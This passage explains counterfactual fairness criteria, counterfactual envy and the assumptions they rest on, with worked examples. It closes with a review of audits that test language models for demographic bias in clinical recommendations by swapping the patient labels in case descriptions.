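In the training example, fewer women than men have work experience, and none of the measures so far accounts for the reason. If employers turned some of the women away, a critic may want to know how those women would have fared with the experience they would have had as men. Counterfactual criteria make that comparison, but they depend on an assumption about the sensitive attribute that an analyst can rarely check and that is much more plausible in some settings than in others.

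### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same, in probability, had that person belonged to a different group. For a treatment rule, this means that

P(T(s) = 1 | X = x, S = s) = P(T(s′) = 1 | X = x, S = s)

for every x. Here T(s) equals 1 if the rule would treat the person under attribute s, given the covariates they would then have. Both sides of the equation concern the same people, those who actually have attribute s and covariates x. The left side is their chance of treatment as they are, and the right side is the chance they would have had with the other attribute.

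To calculate the right side, the analyst needs a causal model, which is a set of equations showing how each covariate depends on the sensitive attribute and on unrecorded background factors. Suppose that a man's months of work experience equal a background factor, U, and a woman's equal U − 12. For a woman with 18 months of experience, the analyst first infers that her U is 30, then changes her sex to male in the equation, and finally recalculates her experience as 30 months.

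A rule that gave a place to anyone with at least 24 months would reject this woman but would have accepted her as a man, so it is not counterfactually fair, even though it doesn't use sex. A rule that required a U of at least 24 would be fair, because sex doesn't affect U. In practice, the office would ask for 24 months from men and 12 from women. Counterfactual fairness can therefore require a rule to use the sensitive attribute, which action fairness forbids.

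Kusner and colleagues give a similar example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that set prices by colour alone would overcharge them. If the relationships are linear, an insurer that used both colour and race would in effect set prices by aggressiveness, and its prices would be counterfactually fair.

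### Counterfactual envy

Counterfactual envy concerns how well a group does on average, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns the decision about each person. Viviano and Bradic adapt envy from the economist Hal Varian's idea that a division of goods is equitable if nobody would prefer someone else's share. In their version, a group's share consists of its covariates and the way the rule treats people with those covariates.

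The definition starts with people in group s₂ who have covariates x, and supposes that the office treats them as it would treat members of group s₁ with the same covariates. Their expected outcome is

V_{π(x,s₁)}(x, s₂) = E[π(x, s₁) Y(1, s₂) + (1 − π(x, s₁)) Y(0, s₂) | X(s₂) = x].

This is their average outcome with treatment and their average outcome without it, weighted by the chance of each. The next step is to average V over the covariates that people would have in group s₁, and to subtract the average for group s₂ with its own covariates and treatment:

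A(s₁, s₂; π) = E_{X(s₁)}[V_{π(X(s₁),s₁)}(X(s₁), s₂)] − E_{X(s₂)}[V_{π(X(s₂),s₂)}(X(s₂), s₂)].

Group s₂ envies group s₁ if the result is positive. (The sentence that introduces this condition in *Fair Policy Targeting* has the inequality the wrong way round, but the formula is right.)

Suppose we use the rule that gives experienced people an 80% chance of a place and everyone else a 30% chance, and that women's chances of having a job a year later are as follows.

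| Women | Chance of a place | In work if treated | In work if not treated | Expected outcome, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With experience | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Without experience | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The first value of V is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54, and the second is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.33. Since 30% of the women have experience, their average is

0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.393.

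With the men's covariates, 50% of them would have experience, and the average would be

0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.435.

Women's envy is the difference, 0.042. About four more women in every hundred would have a job if women had the men's level of experience and the office treated them accordingly.

The calculation changes women's experience but still uses women's outcomes, Y(d, 1), so envy doesn't increase if employers prefer a male graduate of the course to an equally experienced female one. Envy also includes advantages unrelated to the office, because V measures final outcomes and not gains from treatment. Suppose experienced women had a 40% chance of a job without the course, instead of 30%. Envy under the rule would then be 0.046, but it would be 0.02 even if the office treated nobody. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the envy that the office adds.

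Viviano and Bradic add women's envy of men to men's envy of women when the aim is to avoid discrimination in either direction. The two can cancel, as the signed gaps between offices can. If men's outcomes depended on experience as women's do in the table, men would lose 0.042 by having the women's covariates, and the two envies would sum to zero. Someone concerned about women's position should therefore look at women's envy on its own.

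The choice of criterion can change the rule substantially. In the entrepreneurship data, with the larger set of covariates, the rule that minimised envy led to an estimated 37.6% of women and 27.2% of men working in a startup. The rule that minimised the absolute predictive disparity led to an estimated 43.3% of women and 20.8% of men doing so.

### What the assumption requires

To estimate envy, Viviano and Bradic make an assumption with two parts, which they number 5.1:

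(A) Y(d, s) ⊥ (D, S) | X(s), and

(B) X(s) ⊥ S.

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Part (B) makes the attribute unconfounded. Applied to men's covariates, X(0), it means that if the women had been men, they would have had the same mix of experience as the actual men. The office has no record of what the women's experience would have been, so it uses the men's, which is where the 50% in the calculation above comes from.

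Part (A) is a similar condition on outcomes. Among people who would have the same covariates if they were women, how well they would do as women must be unrelated to their actual sex and to whether they received the treatment in the past. The office can then use the outcomes of actual women with a given level of experience to predict how other women would do with the same level.

The assumption rules out any unrecorded factor that influences both the sensitive attribute and the covariates or outcomes. Parents' income may affect a child's schooling without violating the assumption, as long as it doesn't also help determine which group the child belongs to. Neither part of the assumption requires sex to have no effect on experience. The effect can be large, and under (B) in the example, the entire 20-point difference in experience is due to sex.

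Kusner and colleagues address the same difficulty by asking the analyst to also protect the causes of a protected attribute. If race is protected and a mother's race influences her child's, the mother's race should be protected too. Otherwise a lender could base its decisions on the mother's race and still satisfy the definition.

If the assumption fails, Viviano and Bradic advise readers to rely only on the results for predictive disparity, signed or absolute, which requires data on group membership and a representative sample but no causal model. A figure caption and a footnote in their article appear to cite the wrong assumption, giving 2.1, which concerns past treatment, instead of 5.1. This is probably because they numbered the assumption about the sensitive attribute 2.1 in their 2020 preprint.

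### When the data cover only some people

Random assignment in a trial makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that (B) requires the sensitive attribute to behave as if it had been randomly assigned, a condition statisticians call ignorability. Most causal models in the fairness literature imply this condition, though researchers often don't state it.

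Kusner and colleagues built one such model to predict students' first-year law school grades from their college grades and admission test scores, in a way that was fair by race and sex. Their data covered people who had attended law school. (B) holds among law-school applicants only if all the male applicants would still have gone to college and taken the test had they been female from birth. As a group, they would also need to have had the same scores as the women who actually applied. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education. Most of the men would probably never have reached college as women, and the women who did apply were presumably not typical.

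Their other case is an applicant with a disability that halves the hours they can study. Someone who still earns good enough grades to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and would have done extremely well without the disability. Under a model that assumes ignorability, however, the same person would have been an average applicant without the disability. A rule that is fair under this model would give the applicant no credit for overcoming the disability, although giving such credit is one of the main attractions of counterfactual fairness.

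Selection could distort the training example in the same way. Suppose half the men and half the women in a town are determined to find work. All the men register with the office, but only the determined women do. If they were men, 70% of the determined people and 30% of the others would have work experience. Half the registered men are determined, so 50% of the registered men have experience. The registered women are all determined, so 70% of them would have had experience as men, although only 30% actually have it. Their average outcome as men would have been 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.477. Their true envy is 0.084, twice the office's estimate from the registered men's covariates.

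Sex is unrelated to determination in the town as a whole, and becomes related to it only among the people who register. Fawkes and colleagues work out when this kind of selection is harmless. Write R = 1 if a person is in the data, and R(s) for whether they would have been with attribute s. If (B) holds in the whole population, it also holds in the data exactly when

P(R(s) = 1 | X = x, S = s) / P(R = 1 | S = s) = P(R(s′) = 1 | X = x, S = s) / P(R = 1 | S = s′)

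for all covariates x. People may be less likely to enter the data as women than as men, but the reduction must be in the same proportion whatever their covariates. In the town, women register half as often as men, so half of the experienced men and half of the other men should have registered if they had been women. In fact, 70% of the experienced men would have, and 30% of the others.

The condition is occasionally possible to refute. The Adult dataset, which researchers use to test methods of predicting incomes, contains everyone in a set of 1994 US census records who met certain criteria, such as working more than zero hours. Women make up 33% of the dataset but made up 50.9% of the population. A woman's chance of being in it was therefore

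(0.33 × 0.491) / (0.67 × 0.509) = 0.475

times a man's. But a woman who met the criteria was certain to be included. By the condition, her chance of inclusion as a man would have had to be 1/0.475, or about 210%, which is impossible. No model that assumes ignorability can produce the right counterfactuals for this dataset.

A dataset that passes this test may still violate the condition. The test would detect a violation in the law-school data only if some type of woman had a chance above 79% of being in the data, and nobody has shown that such a type exists. Fawkes and colleagues therefore ask the analyst to argue that the condition holds. The analyst might show that the data cover the whole population, as a census does, or are a random sample of it. Otherwise, the analyst would have to argue that the influences on selection happen to cancel exactly, which is hard to do convincingly.

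The entrepreneurship data satisfy neither of the first two conditions, because students had to apply and then reach the final. Viviano and Bradic argue that the assumption holds in their application because nothing in the data causes a person's age or sex. That is a good argument about the population at birth, but the assumption may still fail for the 335 finalists. If women hesitate to apply to such programmes, the women who reach the final may be unusually ambitious. Restricting the study to finalists makes those who received the programme more comparable with those who didn't, but it also makes the assumption about sex harder to defend, so it is safer to give the results for predictive disparity more weight.

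An analyst can't avoid the problem by considering only people who would have been finalists as either sex, because nobody can tell which finalists those are. Fawkes and colleagues compare this to a three-year medical trial in which some patients die of other causes, and nobody can tell which patients would have survived under both treatments. It would be more useful for the office to collect data on everyone who could have applied, if it can.

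### Sex and race

The case for (B) is strongest for sex at birth in data on a whole population. Whether a child is a boy or a girl is largely a matter of chance, in rich and poor families and in every kind of neighbourhood. Fawkes and colleagues treat this as a large randomised trial for the sake of argument, but add that it is only approximately one.

Viviano and Bradic make an exception for race because of the confounding through parents described earlier. A comparison of white and Black applicants would count the effects of differences in their families' education, wealth and neighbourhood as effects of race.

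The remedy that Viviano and Bradic suggest is to condition on background characteristics, Z, that the person's own race doesn't affect. The assumption then becomes

X(s) ⊥ S | Z.

It now only has to hold among people with similar parents. Suppose that half of group 0 and 20% of group 1 have parents who went to university, and that people's chances of having work experience are as follows.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
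|---|---|---|
| Parents went to university | 60% | 50% |
| Parents did not | 40% | 30% |
| Whole group | 50% | 34% |

Without conditioning on parents, the analyst would assume that 50% of group 1 would have had experience if they had been members of group 0. If the analyst holds their actual parents fixed, the figure is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%. This reduces the effect of race on experience from 16 percentage points to 10. If members of group 1 had the same outcomes as the women in the earlier table, their envy would fall from 0.034 to 0.021.

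*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2023) relies on a conditional assumption of this kind. Its method trains a neural network to generate the covariates a person would have had with a different sensitive attribute. The method allows the attribute and the background characteristics to share hidden causes, but assumes no further confounding between the attribute and the covariates it affects. Its guarantees therefore depend on having recorded the right background characteristics, and an office that knows nothing about applicants' parents can't use it.

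Conditioning also requires a judgement about history. If discrimination kept the parents in group 1 out of university, some people would want to count the missing 6 points as an effect of race. Kusner and colleagues would treat the parents' race as a protected attribute too, but, as Fawkes and colleagues reply, the parents' race is correlated with the same advantages one generation further back. They doubt that an analyst could go back far enough to reach a generation in which race was as good as random, so they leave race out of their own analysis of selection.

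### Whether it makes sense to imagine a different race or sex

The difficulties so far come from missing information, but some critics think the counterfactual itself is unclear. Fawkes and colleagues cite several, including the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. Many social scientists regard racial categories as social facts rather than biological ones, tied to a history of unequal resources and opportunities. On this view, an analyst who imagines a Black applicant as white but keeps the applicant's family, its history and the neighbourhood the same has left out much of what being Black consists of. Changing those things as well makes it hard to see what remains of the original applicant.

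One reply is to imagine a smaller change that someone could make. An office could alter only the sex or race recorded on an application and see whether the decision changed. Fawkes and colleagues accept that this test matches a common intuition, that a woman should get in if the same applicant would have got in as a man. The test gives the counterfactual a clear meaning, but it leaves the applicant's history as it was, so it doesn't answer the question that led people to ask for a counterfactual criterion. The rule in the training example would pass the test because it ignores sex, although women's envy is 0.042.

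The objection has a better answer for sex, because something close to chance decides whether parents have a boy or a girl. One can reasonably ask how girls' lives would have gone on average if they had been boys, counting everything that follows from the difference, including how teachers and employers treat them. This comparison doesn't separate employers' discrimination from upbringing or biology, so it may be too broad for some purposes, but it is clear enough to define envy between men and women. Chance doesn't decide a child's race within a family in a similar way, so the objection remains serious for race.

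### Predicting outcomes for the other group

Even if the assumption holds, envy is harder to estimate than predictive disparity. The office has to predict women's outcomes and then average those predictions over men's covariates. In the example, experienced women are 30% of the women but get a weight of 50%. This causes little trouble with a single yes-or-no covariate. But the larger set of covariates in the entrepreneurship data includes students' majors, years of entrepreneurship and startup region, and there are only about 87 women. Some combinations of these covariates will be common among the men and rare or absent among the women, so the analyst has to extrapolate from women with different characteristics.

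For welfare disparity, the doubly robust method uses people's actual outcomes to correct errors in the predictions. The method that Viviano and Bradic propose for envy can't do the same for women with men's covariates, so it uses the predictions alone, and any errors in them carry over to the estimate. They show how this affects the choice of a rule. If the typical error in the predictions shrinks in proportion to n^(−ζ), then with probability at least 1 − 2γ, the chosen rule's regret is no more than

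c₀√(v/n^(2ζ)) + c₀√(log(2/γ)/n).

When ζ is 1/2, this matches the bound for predictive disparity. A simple regression can reach that rate if its equation has the right form. Methods that make fewer assumptions about the form usually converge more slowly. With ζ at 1/4, halving the first term takes 16 times as many people instead of four times as many. The analyst can get the faster rate by assuming, for example, that outcomes depend linearly on the covariates, but if that assumption is false, the estimate will converge to the wrong value.

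This bound guarantees a minimum performance for one method, but another method might do better. For example, an estimator that reweighted women's actual outcomes to match the men's covariates and used them to correct the predictions might converge faster. The formula for the estimator in the 2021 version of the article doesn't match the definition of envy, so code for the original method should follow the definition.

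### How much confounding it would take to change the answer

An analyst who isn't sure about the assumption doesn't have to accept or reject it outright. Sensitivity analysis measures how far the result would move if the assumption were wrong by a given amount. In the training example, let q be the share of the registered women who would have had experience as men. Their envy is then

(q − 0.3) × (0.54 − 0.33) = 0.21 × (q − 0.3).

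| Share who would have had experience as men, q | Women's envy |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 0.021 |
| 50% (the assumption holds) | 0.042 |
| 70% (only determined women register) | 0.084 |

Women's envy is positive if they would have had more experience had they been male. Someone who knows the local labour market may find this easy to establish, and can then be confident that women are worse off because of their lower experience. But they may still have no idea whether the envy is closer to 0.02 or 0.08.

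Researchers have developed more general versions of this analysis, mainly for predictions. In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) first build a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the unrecorded influences on different covariates are unrelated. They then suppose that these influences are correlated, up to some limit, and calculate how much each person's prediction would change in the counterfactual world. In the law-school data, this change generally grew with the correlation but stayed below the unfairness they measured in two ordinary predictors. The comparison is rough because they scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair one. They also consider only confounding between covariates, such as college grades and test scores, and not between the covariates and race.

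*Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) does allow for a confounded sensitive attribute. Instead of envy, it uses a criterion that divides the association between the attribute and the prediction into a direct effect, an indirect effect through covariates such as a defendant's criminal record, and a part due to common causes. The analyst sets a limit, Γ, on how strongly hidden factors may be related to the attribute, where Γ = 1 means no confounding. The method then gives the lowest and highest values each part could have.

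One test used simulated data in which a hidden factor affected both the attribute and the outcome. A model trained without regard to fairness had a direct effect between 0.06 and 0.14. A model trained to be fair on the assumption of no confounding still had a direct effect between 0.05 and 0.06, while one trained to keep the worst case small had a direct effect between 0.00 and 0.01. These are averages over five runs, and the second model's results varied a lot (standard deviation 0.05), so in some runs it may have done about as well as the third. Still, the test shows that a model can pass a causal fairness check and remain unfair because the check left out a confounder.

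Some findings withstand a good deal of confounding. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes an audit that found a model unfair by sex. Even at the strongest confounding analyzed, the lower end of the 95% interval for the measure of unfairness was about 0.21, above the audit's limit of 0.05. An auditor would still need a reason to believe that the real confounding was no stronger than the strongest level analyzed.

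Another approach is to consider many causal models that could have produced the data and report the range of results. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does this for race in COMPAS scores, comparing Black defendants with everyone else. Its 95% interval is meant to contain the fairness measure for 95% of the models compatible with the data. The conclusion about race also depended on the definition of counterfactual fairness used. Even if a range covered every plausible model for one definition, analysts would still have to decide which definition to use.

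## When the difference is also a causal effect

If the sensitive attribute is unconfounded, the difference in treatment rates, C(π), is also the average causal effect of the attribute on people's chances of treatment. The same assumption lets an analyst estimate counterfactual envy. Interpreting C(π) causally requires no extra data, only a good reason to believe the assumption.

### From treatment rates to effects

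Let X(s) again be the covariates a person would have under attribute s. If X(s) is independent of S, then

E[π(X, S) | S = s] = E[π(X(s), s) | S = s] = E[π(X(s), s)].

The left side is group s's treatment rate. The first equals sign holds because the actual covariates of people who have attribute s are X(s). The second relies on the assumption. If X(s) is unrelated to people's actual group, averaging over group s gives the same result as averaging over everyone. Subtracting group 1's rate from group 0's gives

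C(π) = E[π(X(0), 0) − π(X(1), 1)].

The term inside the brackets is one person's chance of treatment with attribute 0 minus the same person's chance with attribute 1. Its average is called the total effect because it includes both the attribute's influence on the covariates and any direct use the rule makes of the attribute. A positive C means that having attribute 1 instead of attribute 0 lowers people's chance of treatment on average.

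In the training example, men's treatment rate is 55% and women's is 45%. Under the assumption, 55% of all applicants would have got a place if they had all been men, and 45% if they had all been women. Only part (B) of the assumption behind envy matters here, because part (A) concerns outcomes, which don't appear in C.

Both parts of the gap also become causal effects. The covariate part is the attribute's effect on the decision through the covariates, and the rule part is its direct effect.

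The result fails if the people in the data are a selected group. In the town where only determined women register, C is still 10 points, but 65% of the registered women would have been treated if they had been men, so being female lowers their treatment rate by 20 points.

### A gap with no effect behind it

Suppose the two groups are religions, and the region where people grow up influences which religion they follow. Region also influences whether they earn a credential, because region 1 has more colleges. Religion itself doesn't influence whether they earn it. The rule treats everyone who has the credential and nobody else.

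| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the credential | 80% | 20% |
| Share of group 0 living there | 70% | 30% |
| Share of group 1 living there | 30% | 70% |

Group 0's treatment rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and group 1's is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. C is therefore 0.24, although nobody's chance of treatment would have been different if they had followed the other religion.

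An analyst who knows each person's region can correct for this by comparing the groups within each region and then averaging the differences. Both groups have a treatment rate of 80% in region 1 and 20% in region 2, so the adjusted difference is zero, which is the true effect.

The same adjustment would be wrong if the group influenced the region. Kusner and colleagues describe a city where segregated housing makes people's neighbourhood depend on their race. If the groups in the table were races and segregation had produced the 70–30 split, the whole 24-point difference would be an effect of race, through its influence on where people can live. The data would be identical in the two cases, so an analyst can't tell an effect of 24 points from no effect without knowing how people came to live where they do.

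### An effect on everyone with no gap

Even when C is a causal effect, it is only an average. Suppose men and women have the same distribution of scores on a test, and sex does not affect anyone's score. An office treats men who score above the median and women who score below it.

| | Decision as a man | Decision as a woman | Effect of being male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | Treated | Not treated | +1 |
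| Score below the median | Not treated | Treated | −1 |

Half of each sex gets a place, so C is zero. But changing anyone's sex while keeping their score would reverse the decision. The effects of +1 and −1 cancel because half the people are in each row. The two-part split doesn't reveal the problem either, since both parts are zero. An analyst would find it by comparing men and women with the same score.

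Bhadane and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen in university admissions. If one department favours men and another favours women, the average direct effect of sex can be zero even though neither department treats men and women equally.

For a rule that treats each person with certainty or not at all, the treatment rates do put limits on how many decisions depend on the attribute. If the attribute is unconfounded and the rates are r₀ and r₁, the share of people whose decision would change lies between

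|r₀ − r₁| and min(r₀ + r₁, 2 − r₀ − r₁).

With treatment rates of 55% and 45%, the decision could depend on sex for 10% to 100% of people. With rates of 4% and 2%, it could depend on sex for 2% to 6%. The second range is narrow because the treatment would be rare whether everyone were male or everyone were female.

### Does counterfactual fairness amount to parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to equal treatment rates. If they were right, an analyst could skip the causal model, which takes expert knowledge to build and a lot of computation to fit.

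They make two claims. One is that every counterfactually fair rule satisfies parity. To see why this might be true, let T(s) equal 1 if the rule would treat a person under attribute s. Counterfactual fairness says that, for people in group 0 with any given covariates, T(1) = 1 is as likely as T(0) = 1. Averaging over all the covariates in group 0 gives

P(T(1) = 1 | S = 0) = P(T(0) = 1 | S = 0).

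The right side is group 0's treatment rate. If the attribute is unconfounded, the left side equals P(T(1) = 1 | S = 1), which is group 1's treatment rate, so the two rates are equal.

Rosenblatt and Witter get the same result by requiring the background factors in the causal model to be independent of the attribute. They note that all the causal models they know of have this property. The region example doesn't have it, and its rule is counterfactually fair with respect to religion, because religion affects nobody's treatment, yet the treatment rates differ by 24 points.

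Kusner and colleagues had considered the connection in the supplement to their original paper. Under their lemma, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies parity if the records determine every background factor it uses, and if any recorded variables it uses are independent of the attribute once those factors are known. The lemma also requires the background factors to be independent of the attribute. In the earlier example, the office can work out everyone's background factor, U, from their sex and months of experience. A rule that requires a U of at least 24 will treat men and women at the same rate if U has the same distribution in both groups.

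The supplement adds that parity will not follow if the records don't determine the background factors, which seems to conflict with the proof above. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, explains in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the passage was mainly about a less standard version of parity and should have been clearer.

### Why parity isn't enough

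Rosenblatt and Witter also claim that a trivial modification can make any rule that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. Their proof defines the background factor as the rule's own output. Because the rule satisfies parity, this factor is independent of the attribute. A new rule that outputs the factor is then counterfactually fair, since changing the attribute doesn't change the factor.

Applying the proof to the reversed-score rule would make "gets a place" a fixed feature of each person that doesn't depend on their sex. The rule is fair to everyone in the resulting model, but it is unfair to everyone in the example as described, where the score stays fixed instead.

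Silva calls this mistake reification, treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a rule satisfying parity can fail counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the causal model. Their theorem applies when the analyst can build any model. But if an office can meet a criterion by choosing a convenient model, the criterion doesn't protect applicants, so Silva's argument is stronger.

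Silva also shows that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness, even when the attribute is unconfounded. Suppose test scores follow a normal distribution within each sex, and an office standardises each score by subtracting the average for the person's sex and dividing by the standard deviation for that sex. The standardised scores satisfy parity, but whether they are counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores the same person would have as a woman and as a man.

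If an office treats everyone above the average for their own sex, a woman one standard deviation above the women's average gets a place. If she were a man, her standardised score would follow a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 1 − ρ², so her chance of a place would be as follows.

| Correlation, ρ | Her expected standardised score as a man | Her chance of a place as a man |
|---|---|---|
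| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 72% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −1 | 0% |

The treatment rates are 50% for both sexes in every row, and the scores in the data would look the same across rows. Nobody can estimate ρ, even with an experiment that assigned sex at random, because nobody has a score as both a man and a woman.

An analyst can set ρ to 1 by assuming that a single background factor determines both scores. Silva shows that parity then implies counterfactual fairness in the simple case where the predictor is a linear function of the score and the attribute. But the single-factor assumption is a strong one to make about individuals, and the result need not hold for other predictors. In the reversed-score example, each person would have the same score whether male or female, so ρ is 1, yet the rule satisfies parity without being counterfactually fair.

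Rosenblatt and Witter also compared three published algorithms for counterfactual fairness with simple benchmarks, using law-school data and two other datasets. Two of the benchmarks were faster, more accurate and, by the study's tests, fairer than the algorithms. One of these benchmarks standardises scores within each group, much as in Silva's example, which keeps the order of people within a group. Standardising is useful for an office that wants parity, but no such test can show what would have happened to each person had they been in the other group.

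### The result for Berkeley

Bhadane and colleagues proved in 2025 that counterfactual fairness implies parity in a model of the Berkeley admissions data. In the model, sex can affect the choice of department, and both can affect admission. They first assume no confounding. They then show that the proof still works if a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, influences both the department and the decision, as long as nothing confounds sex itself.

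If sex was unconfounded among the applicants, the overall gap in admission rates at Berkeley is therefore evidence that admissions were not counterfactually fair. Bhadane and colleagues regard parity as misleading in this case because the gap largely disappears within departments, and they see the same weakness in counterfactual fairness.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, and their supplement offers a "path-dependent" version of the criterion, in which the analyst decides which effects of sex are unfair. If applicants freely choose their departments, the analyst can accept the effect of that choice and object only to the direct effect of sex on admission. Without confounding, the analyst can test this version by checking whether each department admits men and women at the same rate. The two versions therefore lead to different conclusions about Berkeley.

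Bhadane and colleagues also analyse 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, where 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women graduated with distinction. Unlike at Berkeley, the gap remains within academic fields. If hidden factors may affect both the choice of field and the award, we can't tell from the data whether sex has a direct effect. The total effect is easier to estimate, because those factors don't affect a student's sex. It would be about 2.9 percentage points, assuming that the men and women who became PhD students there are comparable. Bhadane and colleagues don't include selection into the PhD in their analysis.

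### Assigning the label at random

Researchers can't assign people's race or sex, but they can change what a written description says about it. Some hospitals are trying out large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, as aids to medical decisions. Many researchers have tested such models by writing copies of a patient description that differ only in the stated group and asking for a treatment recommendation for each.

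In such an audit, the rest of the description, X, is the same whatever the label. The label is therefore unconfounded by design, and

C(π) = E[π(X, 0) − π(X, 1)],

which is the average causal effect of the label on the model's recommendation. The covariate part of the gap is zero, and the rule part is all of it. Researchers usually put every version of each case to the model, so they also see both decisions for the same case. Silva's problem with ρ doesn't arise, because a case, unlike a person, can go through the process twice.

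One of the largest audits is by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended scans such as CT or MRI for patients labelled high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those labelled low-income. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that models were also more likely to send patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. For GPT-4o, different prompts reduced the bias in 67% of cases.

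*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for "other groups". It doesn't define the comparison group or give the rates, so readers can't convert this ratio to a difference in percentage points.

### Later audits

Some of the same researchers ran a similar audit with dizziness cases (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*). They gave 12 models 100 invented cases, each in a neutral version and 33 labelled ones. They asked each model five yes-or-no questions about every version, ten times each, for a total of 2,040,000 answers.

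| Label | Recommendation | Difference from neutral version (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black transgender woman | Mental health referral | −12.2 | −14.0 to −10.3 |
| Black and homeless | Mental health referral | −9.1 | −11.0 to −7.3 |
| Homeless | Mental health referral | −7.7 | −9.5 to −5.9 |
| Low income | Brain imaging | +4.0 | +2.1 to +5.8 |

Several of these effects are the opposite of the 2025 results, in which homeless patients got more mental health referrals and low-income patients got fewer scans. The cases, models and comparison groups all differed, so both studies could be right. But a hospital can't assume that an effect found in one audit will have the same direction for another illness or model. The largest differences were in referrals for ambiguous cases, and clearer diagnostic information reduced them.

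An audit of pain treatment found almost no effect of race or sex. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. They conveyed race and sex by a label or by the patient's name, and compared the models' responses for each patient with those for a white man. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On the clinicians' cases, they could rule out differences of more than about a quarter of a point in the models' 0-to-10 pain ratings.

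The results for opioids, the strongest painkillers, are less precise. On the same cases, only differences in offers larger than about 16 percentage points can be ruled out for every model and group. In a less strict analysis that corrected for fewer tests at a time, six differences were significant, and all favoured Black patients. In one, a DeepSeek model offered an opioid to Black men 10 points more often than to white men. The choice of model mattered far more than the label. The white man received the higher dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model.

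Large audits can also detect effects too small to matter much. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave women a better prognosis than men. The difference was clearly statistically significant but only 0.043 points on a five-point scale.

### Changed answers that average out

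Something like the reversed-score rule occurs in practice. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked five models to rate how urgently emergency patients needed care on a five-level scale. They made 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They then repeated the test after removing the name, age and gender, which left the descriptions in each pair effectively identical.

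| Model | Pairs with different levels | Pairs with different levels, identity removed | Gender gap in the two most urgent levels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.7 |

Gemini gave a different level in about one case in nine when the gender and name were changed, but the gap between women and men was only 2.1 points. The changes went in both directions and partly cancelled out. Some were only between the less urgent levels, which don't count toward the gap. When the researchers told Gemini to ignore demographics, the gap fell to 0.6 points, but the level still changed in 11.7% of pairs. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have thought the instruction had nearly solved the problem.

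The second column of figures suggests that not every changed answer is an effect of gender. Language models can give different answers to the same text, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often, or more often, when there was no identity to change. Most of the changes from these three models could therefore be noise, although the comparison is imperfect because removing a patient's age may make a case harder to judge.

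Noise should favour neither sex, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their overall rate. When DeepSeek's answers differed, the woman got the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man. With identity removed, the ratio was 1.00. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. DeepSeek therefore seems to respond to gender, even though its overall rate of changed answers doesn't show this.

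### What label audits miss about real patients

Randomising the label removes the differences between groups that produce much of the gap in real populations. Suppose a model ignores race but recommends a scan for 70% of patients whose records mention private insurance and 40% of the rest. A label audit would correctly find that race has no effect. But if 60% of white patients and 40% of Black patients have private insurance, the model will recommend scans for 58% of white patients and 52% of Black patients.

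Much of the difference between patients' records is in the wording. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that nine models all recommended less intensive care when the notes described a patient in stigmatising language. If doctors write this way more often about Black patients, the models will treat those patients differently, but a label audit that uses the same notes for everyone won't detect it. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) studies wording that comes from the patients themselves, and finds that models are less accurate when patients tell their own story.

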